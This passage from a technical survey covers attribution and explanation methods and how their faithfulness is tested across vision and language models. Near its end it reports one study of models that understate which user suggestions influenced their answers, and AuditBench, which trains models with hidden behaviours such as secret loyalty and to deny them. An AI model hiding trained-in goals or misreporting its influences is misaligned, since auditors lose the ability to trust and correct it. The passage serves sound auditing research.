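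Suppose three passages have attributions of 4, 2 and 1. Under these attributions, removing the first passage should lower the log-probability more than removing the other two together, because 4 is greater than 2 + 1. But if the second and third passages state the same fact, removing both might lower it by 6. LDS can detect this error, but $\text{Drop}_1$ would miss it because it removes only the first passage.

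Trinh and colleagues report both measures for four methods. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. Higher values are better, but they are not comparable across columns.

| Method | Drop, top passage | Drop, top five passages | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT | 92.2 | 126.4 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 88.7 | 125.5 | 0.81 |
| ContextCite | 45.2 | 92.2 | 0.87 |
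| TokenShapley | 3.5 | 16.7 | 0.12 |

AttriBoT caused the largest drop, and ContextCite had the highest LDS. Trinh and colleagues point out that each measure resembles the method that scored best on it. AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing one passage at a time, which is what $\text{Drop}_1$ measures, and ContextCite fits a linear model to random removals, which is what LDS checks. But the resemblance doesn't determine which method scores best, since on the same questions with Llama-3-8B, ContextCite led on the drop as well, by 41.7 to 23.3.

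Like removal, all these measures can fail to detect that the model used a passage if it had already learned the fact in that passage. A method that ranks such a passage low will pass the test even if the model used it.

Trinh and colleagues therefore add a test based on correct answers. It measures how much of the accuracy gained from the source text remains when the model is given only the top passages, and how much is lost when it is given only the rest. With Qwen3-32B, the top three passages chosen by TracLLM preserved the entire gain, but removing them eliminated only 44% of it. Both can be true because the remaining passages may contain the same information.

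This test's target score is whether the answer is correct, so the test suits someone choosing which passages to show a reader. By Nguyen's rule, it is the wrong test for an explanation of why the model wrote a particular sentence, especially a false one.

### Attributions that do not add up

Researchers can test Integrated Gradients without removing any of the input by checking completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the change in the model's score. Nguyen tested the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B on 60 questions and measured the residual, which is the gap between that sum and the change in score, as a share of the change.

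A router in this model chooses the few sub-networks, or experts, that process each token. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router can switch to other experts, which makes the output jump. The gradients on either side of the jump don't capture this change. If the score rises by 5 along the path and 3 of that comes from jumps, the attributions add up to only 2, leaving a residual of 60% of the rise.

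Nguyen compared ordinary routing, which the model recomputes at each step, with frozen routing, which uses the experts chosen for the real input throughout:

| Integration steps | Median residual, routing recomputed | Median residual, routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

At 200 steps, freezing the routing lowered the residual for 57 of the 60 questions. The same code satisfied completeness almost exactly on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the residual. Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, has no routing that switches along the path, and the residual of its base version fell from 97% with one step to 18% with 256 steps.

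A smaller residual doesn't prove that the frozen map is better. Near the baseline, the model would normally use different experts, so freezing the choice of experts changes the function that the attributions explain. Finding out which map ranks the tokens more accurately would require a deletion test of both.

A ranking can still be useful when the residual is large. On the mixture-of-experts model, the rankings beat random ones for 91% of the generated tokens in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests. Rankings were only slightly worse for tokens with larger residuals (correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). An auditor can therefore use a map with a large residual to decide which words to examine first, but shouldn't report from it that a word accounts for, say, 30% of the score.

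Beating a random order is a low standard, though. Many tokens in a prompt hardly matter, so a method can often pass just by placing one or two important words near the top. The 91% shows that the rankings contain real information, but we would need to compare them with rankings from other attribution methods to judge how good they are.

### Why criteria disagree

Deletion, insertion and LDS can rank explanations differently even when all three are technically sound. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight published criteria in a common form to show where they differ. Some measure whether the attributions predict changes in the score, as LDS does. Deletion tests measure whether the score depends on the top inputs. Insertion tests, and tests that keep only the top inputs, measure whether those inputs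 are enough to support the score.

They prove that these can conflict with an example that has four inputs and a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each select a different pair as the most important:

| Top two inputs | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Drop when the pair is removed (higher is better) | Score with only the pair (higher is better) |
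|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 15 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 19 | 6 |

Each criterion has a different winner. Input 1 matters a lot when all the others are present, but inputs 1 and 2 have almost no effect by themselves. The disagreement doesn't come from measurement error, and more data wouldn't resolve it.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation should establish. An auditor who wants to know whether a harmful answer would have appeared without a certain document should use a deletion test. If a reader wants a short set of passages that supports an answer, testing those passages alone makes more sense.

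Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose those reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting the record of credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

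The notice is correct if the principal reasons are those with the largest shares of the total, but it is a poor choice if it is meant to help applicants find the error that matters most. Removing one problem at a time doesn't settle the issue, because when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, removing only one leaves the penalty in place. Single removals fail for redundant sentences for the same reason.

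### Inputs unlike anything in training

Removing part of an input can produce an input unlike those the model was trained on. If a grey rectangle covers a wheel in a photograph, the model may respond to the rectangle's sharp edges as well as to the missing wheel. A segmentation model might even label the rectangle as an object. The measured drop in the model's score then combines the effect of removing the wheel with the effect of adding the rectangle.

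Text has a less visible version of this problem. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines deletion tests on two models that read DNA. In these tests, researchers replace letters with N, the symbol for an unknown base. DNABERT-2 groups common sequences of letters into single tokens, and an N breaks up these groups, so replacing 20 to 50 letters multiplied the number of tokens by 1.28 to 1.67. HyenaDNA isn't affected in this way, so the same test measured different things in the two models. This disruption occurs whichever letters an explanation ranks first, so it also makes good and bad explanations harder to tell apart.

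Masking letters inside ordinary words can break up tokens in the same way. Researchers can avoid this by replacing whole tokens and keeping the number of tokens the same, although the resulting text may still be ungrammatical.

A more realistic replacement reduces the damage. *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (2026) presents HalluSegBench, which replaces the target object with a similar-looking object of another kind and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. If a model asked to outline the original object still draws a mask there, it is probably relying on learned associations instead of the visible evidence. Because the swap replaces the whole object, it can't show whether a map ranked the object's parts correctly.

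Researchers can also have a generative model fill in the missing pixels, but it may restore the evidence they meant to remove. If they hide a bicycle's wheel and the generative model draws a new one, the score won't fall, and the wheel will look unimportant. Retraining the model being explained on damaged images gets it used to the damage, but the test then applies to the retrained model, which may rely on different evidence from the original.

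The simplest safeguard is to also hide the same number of randomly chosen inputs, in patches of the same shape, and compare the drops in score. If hiding the top-ranked patches lowers the score by 0.5 and hiding random patches lowers it by 0.4, most of the drop has little to do with the ranking. The difference of 0.1 is a better guide to the ranking's value than the full 0.5, though it is imprecise because random patches may also contain real evidence.

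## What carries over from vision to auditing language models

Auditors of a language model investigate why it produced some text and whether it would do so again. Suppose a bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a loan has no early-repayment fee. The auditor wants to know whether a document, an instruction or something learned in training led to the claim, and how many other customers will read it. Attribution can help with the first question, but the second concerns many conversations, so an attribution map of one output can't answer it.

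### The argument for transfer

The case for using methods from segmentation and detection in such an audit rests on four premises:

1. Both kinds of output have many parts, which an explanation has to select and combine.
2. Both need a chosen target score.
3. In both, an explanation can confuse the output with the evidence behind it.
4. In both, researchers can test an explanation by changing the input.

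All four are true, but text complicates each of them.

Annotators can outline a bus in an image, but text has no equivalent true mask, because two careful readers may divide a paragraph into claims differently. Readers can also mark only the source sentences that support a claim, not the ones the model used. This is less of a loss than it seems, because comparing an explanation map with an object's outline was never a good test of what the model relied on.

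Choosing a target is harder for text because wordings vary while the meaning stays the same. A pixel keeps its position when the image changes, but a claim can reappear in other words. The auditor cares about the probability of the claim, which is a sum over the set $C$ of all texts that express it:

$$p(\text{claim} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} p(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the chatbot writes "No fee applies" with probability 0.30 and "There is no fee" with probability 0.10. Without a certain document, these probabilities become 0.05 and 0.33. The log-probability of the first sentence falls by 1.8, but the probability of claiming there is no fee falls only from 0.40 to 0.38. Auditors can't list every wording, so they have to sample responses and judge which ones make the claim.

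Confusing output with evidence is also a worse problem in text, because a model's earlier outputs become inputs to its later ones. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to a question about an image and then explain the answer. One model wrongly answered that a mobile phone was present and said it was next to some headphones. After the researchers hid part of the image, the model answered "No" and wrote that no phone was visible. An auditor who holds "Yes" fixed and explains the sentence about the headphones learns how the model elaborated on its mistake, but has to explain the "Yes" to find out what caused the mistake.

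Intervention has a different weakness, which is that a language model's sampled answers vary from run to run, whereas an ordinary segmentation model returns the same mask each time it processes an image. If the false statement about the fee appears in 2% of responses, an auditor who runs the prompt 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it, and needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If removing a document halves the rate to 1%, the auditor needs roughly 2,300 runs with each version of the prompt for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Re-scoring avoids this sampling but measures only one wording.

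### One search for boxes and captions

Multimodal models take images as input and generate text, so researchers can use them to test directly whether explanation methods from vision also work for generated text. They can keep the same image, the same explanation method and the same way of hiding parts of the image, and change only the output from bounding boxes to sentences.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, did this with a search over image regions. The search ranks the regions in a set $V$, usually 50 to 100 patches of similar pixels, by how well they preserve a target score $s$ when kept and how much they reduce it when removed:

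$$F(S) = s(S) + 1 - s(V \setminus S)$$

Here $S$ is the set of regions selected so far. A greedy search adds the region that raises $F$ most, then tests the remaining regions again. With 50 regions, it tests 50, then 49, and so on, or 1,275 tests in total. Each test takes two model runs, one with only the selected regions and one without them, so the search needs about 2,550 runs.

PhaseWin avoids most of the repeated tests by working in phases:

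1. It tests all remaining regions once and adds the best one.
2. It compares the other regions' gains with the best one's. Strong candidates form a shortlist, very weak ones drop out, and the rest wait for the next phase.
3. It tests shortlisted regions again, starting with the strongest, and adds those that still help.
4. When a new gain falls well below the current reference, it starts another phase.

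Suppose region A raises $F$ by 0.40, B by 0.30 and C by 0.25. PhaseWin selects A and tests B again. B still raises $F$ by 0.28, so PhaseWin selects it too. C now raises $F$ by only 0.05, because it shows the same wheel as A, and the phase ends.

For detections, the target score is the detector's confidence in the object. For captions, it is the mean probability of selected tokens, with the prefix held fixed. In this table, higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. Only results for the same model are comparable.

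| Output and model | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, Grounding DINO | Greedy search | 0.520 | 0.038 | 2,549 |
| | PhaseWin | 0.479 | 0.042 | 537 |
| | D-RISE | 0.441 | 0.040 | 5,000 |
| Boxes, Florence-2 | Greedy search | 0.768 | 0.055 | 2,548 |
| | PhaseWin | 0.762 | 0.047 | 2,184 |
| | D-RISE | 0.748 | 0.097 | 5,000 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Greedy search | 0.628 | 0.435 | 2,932 |
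| | PhaseWin | 0.616 | 0.447 | 1,402 |
| | RISE | 0.554 | 0.502 | 5,000 |

The search therefore works for both kinds of output. PhaseWin needs 79% fewer runs than greedy search for Grounding DINO and 52% fewer for captions, with a modest loss of quality. Part of the search's lead over random masking comes from maximising nearly the same quantities that the insertion and deletion tests measure.

Removing the highest-ranked regions almost eliminates a detection, but a caption's tokens stay fairly likely because many of them follow from the words before them. An auditor who averages over a whole caption is therefore partly explaining words that hardly depend on the image. For tokens whose score changes by more than 0.2 when the whole image is hidden, greedy search had a deletion score of 0.28.

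### Separating image evidence from language habits

The caption experiments follow Chen and colleagues' EAGLE method, which uses greedy search to explain a token, a word or a whole sentence. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE had an insertion score of 0.70 for captions, compared with 0.56 for the better of two gradient-based methods. For single words that name objects, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the best alternative. Its lead was small for questions about images (0.78 against 0.75), where answers depend more on language. EAGLE took 436 seconds to explain a caption, compared with 22 and 63 seconds for the gradient methods, but it needed 18 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 47 and 97.

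Removing either term of the objective made the result on one of the tests worse. Searching only for regions that preserve the caption raised the deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.46 to 0.53. Searching only for regions whose removal damages the caption reduced the insertion score from 0.70 to 0.62.

EAGLE also measures how much each token depends on the image. It adds regions in order of importance and records the token's probability $p_r$ after $r$ regions. The score is the total amount by which the probability exceeds its minimum:

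$$I = \sum_r \big(p_r - \min_j p_j\big)$$

If the probabilities for "cat" are 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, its score is 2.0. A word such as "of" may stay near 0.95 throughout and score almost zero. This score is more informative than a comparison of the full image with an empty one, because a token's probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears.

However, the algorithm in the paper's supplement uses a different formula, which adds up how far the probability lies below its maximum. Suppose the probability of "leash" stays at 0.1 until the last region raises it to 0.8. The main formula gives "leash" a score of 0.7, well below "cat", but the supplement's formula gives "leash" 2.1 and "cat" only 0.8. Anyone who uses these scores to decide which words came from the image needs to check which formula the software implements.

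The experiment closest to an audit tried to correct wrong yes-or-no answers about objects in images. When a model wrongly answered "Yes", Chen and colleagues used "No" as the target and looked for regions that prevented the correct answer. They then removed those regions and ran the model again. With at most 10% of the regions removed, EAGLE corrected about twice as many errors as the best alternative on each of three models. In one image, a surfboard led LLaVA-1.5 to report a snowboard.

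Unlike the model's written explanation, the new answers are direct evidence that the hidden regions affected the error. But a search over dozens of regions may also find a combination that changes an answer by disrupting the image in general. Running the same search on correct answers would show how often this happens.

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, use gradients instead of a search. For each generated token, their method computes how the token's logit depends on the attention weights at every layer. It gives more weight to attention heads, the parallel units that compute these weights, when their strongest gradient falls on the image and not on the text. It then combines the token maps $E_t$ in the same way:

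$$E = \sum_t \delta_t E_t, \qquad \delta_t = \max\big(0,\; g_t^{\text{image}} - g_t^{\text{text}}\big)$$

Here $g_t^{\text{image}}$ and $g_t^{\text{text}}$ are the largest gradients for image and text tokens across all layers and heads. To test this weighting, the researchers built answers with known filler words, such as "I see a cat as well as a dog". The share of the explanation on words that named objects rose from 45% without either weighting to 95% with both.

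These weights, like the token weights in *GLIMPSE*, can hide an invented word. If a model mentions a dog only because dogs often appear in such sentences, the text gradient for "dog" may exceed the image gradient, and the map for that word then gets a weight of zero. An auditor who keeps the separate token weights can still see the problem.

DEX-AR took 0.7 seconds per image, compared with about 12 for RISE, but its results depended heavily on the task. The test removes the highest-ranked pixels and divides the new perplexity by the perplexity on the original image. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the expected answer a lower probability. If the pixels had no effect, the ratio would stay at 1 and the score would be 0.9, because the test adds up the ratio over removals from 0 to 90%. With LLaVA-1.5, the score was 2.31 when the model had to name objects but only 0.93 on general questions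 about images. On those questions, removing the pixels barely changed the probability of the expected answer, so even the best map had little to explain.

Maps for different words in a sentence can also look alike. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, treat this as interference from earlier words. They average maps made from several resized or padded versions of the image, then build a map $c$ from the earlier words and subtract as much of it as fits the current map $a$:

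$$a' = \max(0,\; a - \beta c), \qquad \beta = \frac{a \cdot c}{c \cdot c}$$

On captions by Qwen2-VL-2B, the score for overlap with the named object rose from 39.1 with an earlier method to 44.5. But a higher score doesn't prove that the subtracted heat was an error. If two regions have values of 4 and 2 in the map for "cat" and 1 and 1 in the map of earlier words, $\beta$ is 3 and the second region disappears, though it may have been real evidence for both words. Bousselham and colleagues point out that the image's internal vectors stay the same while such a model generates its answer. Earlier generated words therefore can't have altered the vectors used to make these maps, and shared visual evidence is a more likely reason for the overlap between maps.

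### When box coordinates are tokens

Florence-2 outputs its boxes as a sequence of location tokens, so each detection is also text. This solves the matching problem that D-RISE has when two pedestrians overlap, because an analyst can re-score the tokens for pedestrian A's box without deciding which new box corresponds to it.

It also creates two new problems. Token probabilities ignore the distance between positions. Suppose each token stands for one of 1,000 positions across the image, and hiding a patch changes the probabilities for a box's left edge like this:

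| Position | 200 | 201 | 202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Patch hidden | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The average predicted position moves by only half a step, or 0.05% of the image's width, but the log-probability of the original token, 200, falls by 1.8, which makes the patch look important. The analyst can avoid this misleading result by explaining the average position or the total probability of all positions close to the original.

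The order of the tokens matters too. If the model writes the left edge before the right one, holding the left edge fixed forces it to complete the original box. A patch that would have shifted the whole box may then seem to have no effect on the right edge. Explaining a whole box, like explaining a whole sentence, requires both scoring the fixed tokens and letting the model generate its output again.

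PhaseWin needed only 14% fewer runs than greedy search on Florence-2. Gu and colleagues suggest that the value of each region depended more on which other regions were already visible. Abrupt changes between neighbouring location tokens could contribute to this, but testing that would require comparing token probabilities with average positions.

### Tracing an agent's action over many turns

Agents that call software tools produce long records, and an action may depend on something from many turns earlier. In one airline conversation, an agent told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution gave the highest score to the tool result just before that statement, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance. The agent had relied on the customer's health reason and on an insurance entry in the booking record, which it had looked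 up with an ID the customer gave much earlier.

*Tokengeist* traces such a chain backwards. It attributes the statement to earlier turns, keeps up to three, and explains each of them the same way, going up to eight steps back. It stops at messages from the user or the system. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the agent's request that produced that result, because no language model wrote the result.

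With attention weights from Llama-3.1-8B, this procedure found 89% of the original sources in a set of airline and retail conversations, compared with 19% for a single attribution. The F1 score for links between turns, which accounts for both missed and false links, rose from 20 to 53. The worst-case number of attributions grows exponentially with depth, but in practice the method keeps a list of visited turns, so a 27-turn conversation should need at most about 27 attributions.

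Part of this gain doesn't require access to the model. When the researchers replaced attention with a measure of how similar two passages are in meaning, the same backward tracing still found 77% of the sources. Its F1 score for links was only 15, so attention mainly helped identify the intermediate steps.

Language models produced the reference answers by reading the transcripts, so a benchmark of this kind can show that attribution saves a reader time, but not that it finds influences a careful reader would miss. GPT-4.1 wrote the airline and retail conversations, so Llama's attention shows how one model relates passages of another model's text. In a separate test on conversations that Llama had written, backward tracing was again much better than a single attribution, but the reference answers had the same limitation.

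### Asking models what they relied on

An auditor could also ask the model which information it used. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) compared such statements with measured influence. They gave models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked the models to end each response by naming anything they had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and generated four new answers. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it but gave the same answer at most once without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not followed it, or gave the same answer at least three times without it.

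Nine of the eleven frontier models tested acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50.

Training Qwen3-8B on its own responses, with only the final statement corrected to match the measured influence, raised that statement's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Training the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning instead gave a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning, but the statement shown to the user stayed at 0.50.

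When a suggestion is wrong, a reader can get a good clue to whether it influenced the answer just by checking whether the two agree. The model's own statements are useful when they do agree, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. In those cases, the trained model scored 0.77, compared with 0.49 before training. It still made mistakes on about one in six responses across several kinds of information, and it barely improved when the information was a note in the system prompt. Auditors who suspect a hidden instruction therefore shouldn't rely on these statements.

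The measurement is also uncertain. Suppose a model would give the suggested answer 40% of the time without the suggestion. A test based on four new answers would then classify the suggestion as influential in 48% of cases and non-influential in 18%, and leave the rest unclassified. More samples would reduce this uncertainty, but each piece of information needs its own set of reruns. The trained statement needs almost no extra compute once training is complete, so it suits routine use. Reruns are practical for auditing a single serious error.

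### Looking for a trained-in behaviour

Sometimes an auditor has no suspicious sentence to explain, but wants to know whether training gave the model a hidden tendency. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of audit on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

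The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. Sparse autoencoder features gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering the internal activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

Tools that used the model's internals helped on some easier targets. For models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. For models that had learned from example conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools.

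This is strong evidence against expecting a list of active features to reveal a hidden behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about attribution. The tool recorded the 50 strongest features at each token for 50 general prompts, which may not activate features for a secret loyalty. The agent could use attribution only after finding a suspicious response, to trace which features contributed to it.

Some tools revealed useful evidence when tested separately but didn't help the agent in a full investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent used these tools too little, couldn't separate signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Reading responses was often enough to detect flattery and self-promotion, which appeared in ordinary conversation. The biggest gains came from producing more varied text to read.

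### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from vision | For text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the target score before comparing explanations | Carries over | A word, a sentence and a claim can depend on different inputs |
| Don't assume that the model used an active concept | Carries over | Features can be active without affecting the response |
| Search for regions that preserve or remove a prediction | Carries over with changes | The search works for captions, but many words depend mainly on earlier words |
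| Keep the original output as the target when the input changes | Carries over with changes | The exact wording can become unlikely while the claim remains, so auditors also need new responses |
| Hold the object fixed to see what else matters | Carries over with changes | A fixed prefix hides influence that passed through earlier words |
| Combine the maps of all parts | Carries over with changes | Equal weights favour filler, and weighting by image evidence can hide invented words |
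| Check the map against a human outline | Fails | People can mark supporting passages, but not the passages the model used |
| Treat one output as the model's answer | Fails | A sampled response doesn't show how often the model would repeat it |
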